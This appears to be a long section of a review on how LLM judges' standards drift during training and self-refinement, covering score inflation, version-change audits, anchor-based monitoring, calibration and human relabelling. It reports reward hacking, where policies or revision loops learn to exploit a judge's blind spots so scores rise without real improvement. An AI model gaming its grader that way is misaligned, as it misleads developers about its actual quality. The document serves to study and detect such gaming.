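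Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revise 23 college application essays five times. The same model acted as author and judge under different prompts. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and its prompt included earlier versions and comments. People with a background in the humanities scored the same essays against the same rubric, and none of them saw more than one version of any essay.

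With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores. People saw little improvement after the first revision, except in grammar and punctuation, and gave lower overall scores to the last version. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each version without the conversation history. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation depended partly on the history.

Pan and colleagues let the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores clearly diverged from human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, though with only 23 essays in each arrangement, a smaller gap could have gone undetected. The researchers suggest that a shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4's scores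 were also inflated, but people did see improvement in the later versions of its essays.

A revision history raised scores in Pan and colleagues' study, whereas a revision label and a low previous score lowered them in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that Pan and colleagues' judge saw an essay that had visibly followed its advice, while the other judges saw a low grade attached to a text that nobody had revised. Neither study tested this explanation.

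Scores can also inflate when the judge sees very little history. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran ten rounds of self-refinement in which the model saw only the latest version and comments. In translation from Yoruba to English, a human rater found no measurable improvement, but the gap between GPT-4's score for its own translation and the human score grew from 8.1 to 14.6 on a 25-point scale. For Gemini, the gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6. In one example, GPT-4 kept the same mistake about diabetic mice through two revisions. The human rater scored the three versions −11, −12 and −11, where 0 is perfect, while GPT-4 scored them −11, −10 and 0.

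Some of this growth may come from how the loop chose its answers. It kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Suppose eleven versions are equally good and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in Yagubyan's study. The highest of the eleven scores will be about 0.95 points above the average. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version would then show nearly a point of progress from noise alone, even if the judge's standard stayed the same. Scoring the chosen version again in a fresh prompt would remove this part of the gain, but it would not correct for errors that the judge consistently overlooks.

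A loop can exploit those consistent errors even when the judge's prompt contains no history. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system where this happened. A revised prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

### Which training loops have this problem?

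If a training loop scores each answer in its own call, with only the request, the answer and the rubric in the prompt, earlier answers and scores can't affect the judge's score. The judge may still be noisy or easy to fool.

When a training loop grades a whole group of answers in one prompt, the judge may score an answer lower because it follows stronger ones, which is called a contrast effect. GRPO would not be affected if every answer lost the same number of points, but an answer that happens to follow several strong ones may lose more than the others. Shuffling the order would stop this from consistently favouring certain answers, but would leave extra noise. Contrast would also tend to lower scores as the policy improved, because each answer's neighbours would improve too, so the training curve would understate progress.

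When the prompt includes good answers from earlier in training along with their scores, the answers would make a new one look worse, but their high scores would pull its score up. Yao and colleagues separated these two effects and found that past decisions mattered more when the past cases were near-copies of the new one. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests after correctly approved cases and 28.7% after correctly denied ones. If a judge's own scores are added to the examples it sees later, an inflated score could raise the next one. Some developers show a judge a scored example to keep its scoring consistent, as in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), but a fixed example doesn't create this feedback loop.

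When a system revises an answer until it passes, a low score carried over from the last round can make the judge reject a version it would otherwise accept. A shared conversation can cause the opposite error, where the judge accepts a version that people consider no better. If developers then train the policy on the accepted versions, the training data will include these wrongly accepted ones.

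## How can one tell whether the policy improved or the judge changed?

The most direct way to check a judge is to have it score stored answers again and see whether the average score changes by more than chance would explain. School assessments use this test on human markers.

### Marking old answers again

TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science in schools, compares results from one round to the next. Computers mark most of the questions, but people still mark many of the written answers, so a country's results could rise just because its markers became more lenient. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes two safeguards. The marking guide for a repeated question has to stay the same, and everyone who marks repeated questions also marks a sample of 200 answers per question from the previous round.

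When markers in 2023 rescored answers from 2019, they gave the same score as the earlier markers in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the subject and grade (Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues, 2025, *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data*). Two people marking the same answer in 2023 agreed in 94% to 97% of cases. Most of the disagreement between years may therefore be ordinary disagreement between markers, although the second set of figures covers more questions.

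The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US test, uses the same method and calls it trend scoring. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, gives current markers a pool of answers that earlier markers scored. Agreement between years should come close to the agreement between two markers in the earlier year. For questions with two or three possible scores, NCES allows a difference of 8%.

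High agreement can still hide a shift in one direction. Suppose markers rescore 200 answers and change 20 of the scores by one point, so agreement is 90%. If 10 scores went up and 10 went down, the average is the same as before. If all 20 went up, the markers have become more lenient. A second statistic, which NCES's *t statistics* sets out, distinguishes these cases:

t = D / (s / √N)

D is the average of the new scores minus the old ones, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and N is the number of answers. In the example, t is 0 if the changes balance and about 4.7 if they all go up. Marking stopped whenever t fell outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, and a supervisor discussed answers with the markers or retrained them before they continued. About 15% of checks would stop the marking even if nothing had changed. NAEP could accept that many false alarms because each one only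 delayed the marking.

The choice of old answers also matters. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), a research report on NAEP's method, shows that both statistics can be misleading when the answers are selected in certain ways, including when software did the scoring. A training team could easily make this mistake by storing only the best-scoring answer from each group of eight. If the eight are equally good and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the stored score will be about 0.85 points too high on average. When an unchanged judge scores those answers again, it will seem to have become harsher by that amount. The team can avoid this by choosing answers at random, or by scoring the chosen answers a second time on the first day and using only the second score as the baseline.

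### Replacing one judge version with another

Zhang and Yang applied this test to AI judges. They collected 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine learning conferences and kept the text fixed while replacing each judge with a newer version from the same family. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 sound ones and 12 with known flaws, and used most of the others to check whether the anchors gave accurate results.

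| Version change | Shift on anchors (standard deviations) | Shift on pool (standard deviations) | Rank agreement on pool | Share of top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

The new version of the Qwen judge was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient on both sets of proposals, so a team that switched versions during training would see its scores jump even if the policy hadn't changed.

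The average shift is a poor measure of how the Gemma judge changed. Across the pool it was 0.11, which could be chance, but it combines large shifts in opposite directions. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. If a policy's answers improved from the weak group to the strong one, the measured gain would be 1.23 standard deviations larger with the new judge than with the old one. The team could rescore a mixed set of old answers, find almost no change in the average, and wrongly conclude that the judges were interchangeable.

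Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. Zhang and Yang ruled out a fault in the software that read the scores. The new version's written comments were specific to each proposal and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, but its scores rarely differed. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same version still distinguished good code from bad, so a judge that works on one task can fail on another.

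The turnover in the top 30% needs a baseline too, because a noisy judge selects somewhat different proposals each time it runs. The version change replaced more of the selection than a repeat run with the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Most of Mistral's 59% turnover therefore seems to come from noise and ties rather than a new preference. For Gemma, most of the turnover came from the version change.

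These shifts may occur because the newer model knows more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions the same short list of facts about each proposal. This changed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 or more. The facts came from a model, so lists written by experts might have changed the gap more.

### A 200-call audit before switching

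Zhang and Yang propose an audit that a team can run before it uses a new judge. The old and new versions both score a set of anchors that includes good, flawed and ordinary work from the team's own task. The audit takes about 200 calls, roughly enough for each version to score 48 anchors twice. The team then asks three questions in order and acts on the first "yes".

| Question | Sign of trouble | Action |
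|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of the scores have one value, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's own repeated rankings | Rescore the old answers, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of anchors fall on different sides of the selection cut-off | Calibrate old scores to the new scale |

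The order of the actions matters because calibration takes the least effort and is the easiest to misuse. It uses the anchors to fit a rule that converts old scores into new ones. This works only if the judge's scores have all shifted by the same amount.

Even when calibration suits the change, it mostly corrects the average score. For Qwen, a conversion fitted on 40 anchors only reduced the average error in predicting the new judge's score for a proposal from 0.833 to 0.811. For Gemma, every conversion that Zhang and Yang tried did worse than leaving the old scores unchanged.

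The three categories also overlap. Zhang and Yang treat Qwen's change as mainly a change of origin, but on the full pool its two versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself. If the second question were applied strictly to the pool, rescoring would be needed.

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the three version changes do not test them independently. They then froze the thresholds and tried two more pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the audit recommended calibration. Rescoring the pool showed a larger shift in the same direction, 0.73 standard deviations. Calibration reduced the share of proposals that the two judges placed on different sides of the cut-off from 33% to 19%. The audit also recommended calibration for the other pair, two DeepSeek models, but Zhang and Yang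 did not check this by rescoring the pool.

The anchors showed the right direction of shift wherever the pool result was clear, but they overstated the Gemma shift and understated the GPT one. An audit of this size can stop a team from adopting a broken judge, but its estimate of the shift is too rough to subtract from a training curve.

### Are newer judges better?

A change in the judge would matter less if each new version were more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges. It tests each step from one size or release to the next on three datasets, in which the judges chose the better of two answers.

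Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a significant gain after correction for the number of tests. Both compared the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to the one with 4 billion. On a dataset of deliberately misleading pairs, accuracy rose from 46% with the smaller model to 62% with the larger. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons was significant, and accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The best judge also depended on the dataset.

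Two judges with the same accuracy can often disagree. If each is right on 80% of pairs but they make their mistakes on different pairs, they will disagree on 40%. Replacing one with the other during training could then change what the policy learns, even though both have the same benchmark accuracy.

Larger and newer judges tended to be less sensitive to the order of the answers. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. The newest MiniMax release still changed 14.7%, even though the order has nothing to do with the answers' quality.

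### Checking anchors throughout a run

Li's method checks continuously for changes a provider makes to the judge without notice, which an audit before a planned switch cannot catch. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores a sample, and a monitor raises an alarm if quality seems to fall. Li designed the method for finished products, but it could also run alongside training.

The current judge regularly rescores randomly chosen anchors. Li's main experiments used 200 anchors, and the judge rescored one after every five ordinary answers.

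The next step compares the judge's score y with the human label h. Both run from 0 to 1, and Li converts the difference to the same range:

gap = (y − h + 1) / 2

The gap is 0.5 when the judge and the human agree, and 0.52 when the judge gives 0.74 and the human gave 0.70. The baseline is the average gap over all the anchors at the start. Because the test measures only change from this baseline, a judge that has always been a little generous does not trigger an alarm.

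The test itself works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The evidence starts at 1. To test for leniency, each new anchor multiplies it by

1 + stake × (gap − baseline)

A parallel bet with the sign reversed tests whether the judge has become harsher. The method sets each stake using only earlier anchors, and caps it so that the evidence can never become negative. If the judge has not changed, the gaps average out to the baseline and the expected multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the evidence ever reaching 200 times its starting value is at most 1 in 200, no matter how long the test runs or how often someone checks it.

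A rubric with five criteria needs ten bets, one in each direction for each criterion. With a threshold of 200, the chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is at most 10/200, or 5%. In general, the threshold is twice the number of criteria divided by the false-alarm rate the team will accept.

Suppose the baseline gap is 0.52, the stake is 1, and the judge becomes more lenient, raising the gap to 0.57. Each anchor then multiplies the evidence by 1.05, so the evidence passes 200 after 109 anchors (1.05¹⁰⁹ is about 204). With one anchor for every five ordinary answers, that takes 545 ordinary answers. The judge's shift is sizable, since a rise of 0.05 in the gap means that its score rose by 0.10, or a full point on a scale from 0 to 10.

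Real gaps also vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the test. If they alternate between 0.77 and 0.37, the average is still 0.57, but the multipliers are 1.25 and 0.85. Every two anchors then multiply the evidence by 1.0625, compared with 1.1025 for a constant gap of 0.57, and the test takes about 175 anchors to raise the alarm. A higher stake can speed up detection. Using a single overall score instead of five criteria would lower the threshold to 40.

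The guarantee also requires an accurate baseline. Li stored the original judge's scores, so an unchanged judge always matched them exactly. A judge with sampling noise should score each anchor several times at the start. Otherwise, a small error in the baseline can build up over a long run until it looks like a change in the judge.

### Deciding what caused an alarm

Li combines the anchor test with the monitor that watches the product's scores. If only the monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the product. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of answers after the monitor does, the method attributes the change to the judge. If neither raises an alarm, it reports no change.

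The waiting period is necessary because a harsher judge lowers the product's scores as well as the anchors' scores. The monitor may react to the drop in the product's scores first, and without a wait the team would blame the product. If both the product and the judge changed, the method reports only the judge's change, since a changed judge's scores are not good evidence about the product.

Li tested the method by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of 1,200 chatbot answers. The new judge was more lenient on most criteria, by up to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The anchor test raised an alarm in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers after the change. When comparing it with other tests, Li reports a detection rate of 97%, presumably because two of the alarms came before the change. On a second dataset, which contained summaries, the test detected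 the same replacement in 50 of 60 runs.

Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors, one scored after every 20 answers, the test detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

The method never misclassified this replacement as a decline in the product, but that test was easy because the monitor detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. Li therefore also told the original judge to grade more strictly. In 120 runs with chatbot answers, half of the runs also included a real decline in the product. The method identified the product as the only cause in 29 runs with a waiting period of 50 answers and in 10 with a period of 300. With summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, the number fell from 5 to 0 with the longer period.

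A common alternative is a rolling z-test, which repeatedly compares recent gaps with the baseline and raises an alarm when a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. That rate applies to a single check, and over 20 independent checks the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. When Li ran the test after every anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. NAEP's rule has a similar weakness if markers check often, but a supervisor looks into each alarm before anyone draws a conclusion.

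Scores usually rise during a training run, so the monitor would have to look for rises as well as falls. The anchor test already covers both. If the anchors show that the judge became more lenient around the time the policy's scores jumped, the team should not credit the policy until it has rescored the answers from before and after the jump with a single judge. When the judge trains along with the policy, the anchors also have to stay out of the judge's training data. Otherwise, the judge could learn their labels while its standard shifts on everything else.

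The test can miss a change that affects only one kind of answer. Li pools all topics, so if a judge becomes more lenient only about code, the anchors on other topics dilute the shift. The human labels can also become outdated. If a team decides that helpful answers should now be shorter, a judge that correctly follows the new standard may start to disagree with the old labels.

### What old answers can't reveal

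Anchors cannot show whether the judge grades new kinds of answers well. A fixed judge will pass the anchor test throughout a training run, even if the policy learns to make errors that the judge misses.

Kleinkop and colleagues' experiments show how quickly a fixed judge can lose agreement with people when the cases change. The judge scored 500 conversation turns from online shopping chatbots on a scale from 1 to 5, and at scheduled points a second model rewrote the judge's prompt to match human ratings of earlier turns. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores. The next rewrite came only after turn 265, so the same judge scored the turns just before and just after the change.

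In one set of runs with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the average error rose from 0.36 points before the change to 1.10 after it. The rewritten prompt had been much more accurate than the original before the change, but afterwards its error was 78% higher than the original's. An anchor set of earlier cases would have shown no change.

The new cases weren't harder in general, since Kleinkop and colleagues' figures imply that the original prompt's error fell from about 0.80 to 0.62 at the same point. The rewritten prompt had probably become too specialised to the earlier cases, though the experiment doesn't establish this. A prompt rewritten by another method was less affected, and its error rose from 0.37 to 0.58.

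The first rewrite after the change raised the error to 1.33, but the next one, after turn 417, brought it down to 0.44. A team should therefore check a revised judge on new cases before relying on it. In another set of runs, the researchers rewrote the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 human-rated turns reached 0.4. The overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 when they rewrote it on schedule.

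These experiments used an abrupt, artificial change and gave the system a human rating for every turn immediately. In training, the answers usually change gradually, human ratings are scarce, and the policy earns rewards for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Agreement may therefore fall more slowly, and the drop may be harder to notice.

### Adding fresh human labels

To detect this kind of failure, a team needs people to periodically grade a random sample of on-policy answers. It can then compare the judge's agreement with these grades to its agreement with human grades at the start of training. A reference judge costs less than human graders but may miss the same errors as the training judge.

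Human graders' standards may shift too, so the sample they grade should include some old anchor answers, mixed in without labels. Suppose the judge now scores new answers 1.1 points higher than people do, and the old anchors 0.3 points higher than the same people do today. The 0.8-point difference is specific to the new answers. Subtracting one gap from the other cancels out any general change in how strictly people grade, but not a change that affects only good answers.

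The average gap does not show whether the judge still ranks answers as people do, so graders should also compare several answers to each request.

Missed errors become harder to measure as the policy improves. If a policy is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 200 answers contains about 10 wrong ones. If the judge rejects 4 of these, its estimated true negative rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. The team would need a much larger sample, or a separate search for wrong answers, to tell whether the judge had become worse at catching them.

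Together, the two tests give four possible results.

| | Judge agrees with people on new answers as well as before | Judge agrees with people less on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores on old anchors unchanged** | No sign of a problem with the judge. If human scores rose too, the policy probably improved. | Loss of validity. The judge is the same but grades the new answers less accurately. |
| **Scores on old anchors changed** | The judge changed but still suits the new answers. Old and new scores are not directly comparable. | The judge changed and grades the new answers less accurately. Either the change or the new answers could be responsible. |

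The first result is only as reliable as its samples, since a small anchor set can miss a real change. Saturation can produce the second result if the judge gives the same top score to answers that people still see as different. In the third case, the change may have improved the judge, and the team can restore a fair comparison by having the new judge score stored answers from earlier policies.

In the fourth case, the old judge can help find the cause. Suppose the judge scored answers 0.2 points higher than people did at the start, and the new version scores the latest answers 1.3 points higher. If the old version scores those same answers 0.9 points higher than people do, then 0.7 of the 1.1-point increase would have occurred without any change in the judge, and the new version added 0.4. Going back to the old judge would therefore remove only about a third of the increase. This comparison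 requires running the old version, which may be impossible once a provider has withdrawn it.

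## How can a judge's standards be kept fixed during training?

Developers can try to prevent shifts in a judge's standards as well as detect them. Each method holds something fixed, but stable standards may still be wrong. A kitchen scale that always adds 50 grams measures changes in weight accurately, although every reading is wrong. But a judge that always overrates confident answers will overstate progress if training makes the policy's answers more confident.

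| Method | What stays fixed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the judge | Weights, prompt and sampling settings | The policy learns to make errors the judge misses |
| Reference answers | The answer that each new one should match | Good answers that differ from the reference lose marks |
| Scored examples in the prompt | An example and its score | The example's score may be wrong |
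| Calibrated scores | The conversion from the judge's output to a probability | The conversion may not suit new tasks |
| Grounding in checkable tasks | The answer keys | Accuracy may not carry over to open-ended tasks |
| Expert settlement | The settled labels | The labels cover only cases that experts saw |

### Freezing the judge

Keeping a judge's weights, prompt and sampling settings the same throughout a training run rules out score inflation and leaves only random noise. The amount of noise depends on the model and its settings. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges score a sample of texts three times. On news summaries, their measure of disagreement between the repeated scorings ranged from nearly 0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at temperature 0, to 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna.

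Developers also need to freeze the program that reads the judge's output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote a judge's instructions for rating software from 1 to 5. One rewrite deleted the whole rubric, so the judge's output contained no ratings, and the program reading it silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's original ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions.

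A frozen judge can still come to agree less with human scores. The *VeriFine* project trains models to explain driving decisions. Its first judge's scores had a 0.72 correlation with human scores on mostly ordinary driving scenes, but only 0.07 on challenging scenes collected later. The drop across all answers was probably smaller, because the developers looked for cases where the judge seemed uncertain or inconsistent. The later answers came from a newer policy, but the scenes were also harder, so the change in policy may not explain the whole drop.

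### Reference answers and scored examples

Developers can give the judge a fixed reference answer for each request, so that its scores depend less on its own standard of quality. *VeriFine* tracks the policy's progress using a judge that compares the policy's explanation of a driving decision with a human-checked one. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human scores.

However, a good answer can differ from the reference. A driver approaching a parked van might safely slow down or change lanes, but the reference may describe only one of these. In Wahi's example from contract review, a model and a human reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The model's reason was that the contractor could not control revenue, while the reviewer's was that the target belonged in another type of contract. The judge failed the model because its explanation lacked an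 expected phrase.

The reference can also be wrong. In another of Wahi's cases, faulty software had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The model correctly flagged the contract, but the system that was improving the model's instructions treated this as a mistake and deleted the tax rules. Keeping that label fixed would have kept pushing the model toward wrong answers.

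A cheaper option is to show the judge another answer with its score, as an example of what that score means. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* reports a test of this on 1,753 questions, each with one good answer and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and it got a question right if it scored the good answer higher than the other three.

The judge got 71.7% of the questions right without an example. Accuracy was 73.8% with a weak answer as the example, and 72.4% with either a good answer or an example from a different category. Showing both a good and a weak answer helped by a similar amount. These gains are small relative to the baseline's margin of error of about 2 points. When the judge averaged eight scores per answer, accuracy was 81.5% without an example, and adding one changed it by at most 0.2 points. A single sentence about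 what mattered in each category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, helped more, adding 3.0 points with one score per answer and 2.1 with eight.

The test measured ranking, so it can't show whether examples keep scores stable. All four answers to a question shared an example, so an example that raised all four scores by a point would not have changed accuracy. The examples also varied from question to question, and their scores came from a single call to the judge's own model, so at best they keep the judge consistent with its own earlier scores.

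To keep the scale fixed, developers would need to use the same human-scored examples in every prompt. They should also avoid examples that closely resemble the answer under review, since Yao and colleagues found that past decisions influenced a model most when the past cases were nearly identical to the new one.

### Calibrating the prompt before training

Developers can adjust a judge's prompt until its scores match human scores and then freeze it for the training run. Wahi tried this with a judge that rated 54 software repositories from 1 to 5. The table shows how often its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings and the average difference between them.

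| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for server code that leaks memory | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for interface code that leaves subscriptions open | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

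Stricter wording did not help. The judge matched 25 repositories at the start and between 23 and 25 in the next four rounds. Asking for the explanation before the score raised the number from 23 to 28. Wahi argues that a model that gives its score first then writes reasons to justify that score, whereas reasons written first can affect it. The gain could be partly chance, although the average error also fell by 0.15.

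Another weakness is that senior engineers provided the reference ratings for only 15 of the repositories. A model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39, so for most of the repositories the test measured agreement with another model.

Other evidence on whether a judge should explain before giving its verdict is mixed. In Han and Kim's study, the official grading prompt for the medical benchmark HealthBench asked for an explanation first. Its grades agreed with doctors' grades less than those from a prompt built from the benchmark's guidelines, by 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the prompts may have differed in other ways. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' training experiments, policies usually did best when the judge gave its verdict before commenting. A team should therefore test the order on its own task.

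Prompts can also fit the labelled examples too closely. Wahi's final prompt matched 80% of the ratings on the 15 repositories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on all 54. If the 54 include those 15, it matched about 41% of the rest. *RubricForge*, the method in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), is designed to limit this problem. It gives a model the cases that a frozen judge scored wrongly, prompts it to write a better rubric, and chooses among the candidates by their accuracy on separate labelled cases.

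### Tying scores to the chance of being correct

Unlike a score of 7 out of 10, a probability that an answer is correct has a definite meaning outside the judge's scale, because about 70% of the answers that receive 0.7 should be correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used such probabilities as the reward for training a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems.

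Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model, reads a problem and an answer without seeing the answer key. It chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" and gives a probability for each. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then convert the judge's probability p that the answer is correct into the reward r:

r = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

The logit of p is log(p / (1 − p)), which turns a probability into a number of any size, and σ turns the result back into a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor chose a and b to fit 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and froze them at 1.036 and −0.556. The judge was too generous compared with the labels, and b corrects for this. For example, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71.

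For comparison, the researchers trained another policy with a judge that used the same underlying model, prompt and calibration procedure, but took its probabilities from how likely the model was to write each option's letter. Each run produced 25,600 on-policy answers, which they checked against the answer key.

Calibration error measures how far a judge's probabilities are from the actual share of correct answers. It is calculated by grouping answers with similar probabilities, then averaging the gap between each group's average probability and its share of correct answers, with larger groups given more weight. The error was 0.074 for the new judge and 0.141 for the comparison judge.

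The new judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers for all 100 training steps. If 60% of a batch were correct, the average reward would be 0.54 to 0.56. The comparison judge's scale was also fairly stable, but its average was further off, at 0.09 to 0.13 below the share of correct answers.

Neither policy seems to have learned to exploit its judge, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration prevents reward hacking. Both judges were much larger than the policy, which may have helped prevent exploitation. Being larger may not be enough, though, since Wang's largest judge also came to accept many more errors from policies much smaller than itself.

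Better calibration also did not clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the new judge, 75.5% with the comparison judge, 76.9% with the answer key as the reward, and 72.8% with random rewards. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1).

One reason is that in 57% of the training groups, the eight answers to the problem were all correct or all wrong. These groups gave the policy almost no signal under either judge, however accurate its probabilities were, so a better judge could help only with the other 43%.

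The calibration was also less accurate on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that the original model usually failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The constants a and b had been fitted on a set with a higher share of correct answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting them with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but had not tested this. A team that moves to harder tasks as its policy improves may need new constants even if the judge's weights never change.

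These tasks all had answer keys, so the researchers could label the calibration answers easily and check every answer during training. For advice or essays, people would have to decide what counts as a good answer, and a team could check the probabilities only on the sample people had graded. The experiment also used only one policy and one run per reward.

### Does accuracy on checkable tasks carry over?

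Many training runs combine tasks that have answer keys with open-ended ones. In 2025, Kimi described such a system for its model Kimi K2. The model scores its own answers against rubrics on tasks such as research reports. The system also uses on-policy answers to tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and programming competitions.

Developers can ground a judge by training it on problems with checkable answers. For example, the policy writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program finds that five are correct. The judge compares the solutions without seeing the answer key, and the developers train it to prefer the correct ones. They repeat this with each new policy's answers, so the judge keeps learning from recent errors while the answer key stays fixed. They then use the same judge to grade essays.

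This works only if the judge's accuracy in math carries over to essays. A judge might get better at finding arithmetic mistakes and still be just as easily impressed by confident prose. Checking it against the answer keys would confirm that its mathematical judgments were still accurate, but would not test its standard for essays.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a narrower kind of transfer. They used the constants fitted on mathematics to convert the judges' probabilities on four other kinds of task. The table shows the calibration error before and after the conversion.

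| Task | New judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Programming | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

The constants from mathematics helped the new judge on all four tasks but made the comparison judge worse on all four. Whether the constants transfer therefore depends on the judge, and a team has to test this. Even the new judge remained too confident about programs, perhaps because it read the code without running it. Of the programs it gave a raw probability above 0.9, only 74% were correct. Refitting the constants on 100 labelled programming answers reduced the error from 0.142 to 0.090.

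The test does not show whether grounding works for essays, because it transferred two constants rather than an ability to judge, and all four tasks had answers that could be checked automatically.

### Letting experts settle disagreements

Open-ended tasks need human labels. *VeriFine* collects them gradually, when the policy stops improving or its rewards no longer match the reference-based judge's scores. It selects answers from the newest policy that seem hard to judge, and experts score them. An AI agent then revises the judge's rubric to bring the judge's scores closer to the experts'.

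When revisions stop helping, the experts review the remaining disagreements and the judge's explanation and marks on each criterion. They can correct the judge, clarify the rubric or change their own scores. The developers accept a new rubric only if it improves agreement on the latest cases without substantially reducing agreement on earlier ones.

The correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85. It rose from 0.67 to 0.85 when the judge used the same underlying model, Claude Opus 5, before and after calibration, which is a better estimate of calibration's effect. Agreement could also have risen because the experts moved towards the judge's views. The developers reduced this risk by freezing the test labels and keeping them out of the revisions, but experts who had read the judge's explanations might still have labelled later cases more like the judge.

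Training with the revised judges also produced better policies. VeriFine trained a policy with each of three successive judges, starting from the same base model each time. The table shows how the reference-based judge, which stayed fixed, scored each policy.

| Judge used for rewards | Randomly chosen training data | Data chosen with the judge's help |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.6 | 60.6 |
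| First | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Second | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Third | 68.5 | 71.6 |

The middle column shows the effect of the rewards alone. Training on random data made the policy slightly worse with the first judge but raised its score by 8 points with the third.

The measured gain also depends on which judge does the scoring. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that the policy improved from 68.05 to 83.13, or about 15 points. Those scores come from the final version of the judge that trained the policy. The gain was 11 points under the reference-based judge.

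Settling AI judges' disagreements without human input can make the judges more consistent but no more accurate. Han and Kim found the criteria on which their five judges disagreed most and had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, clarify them. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

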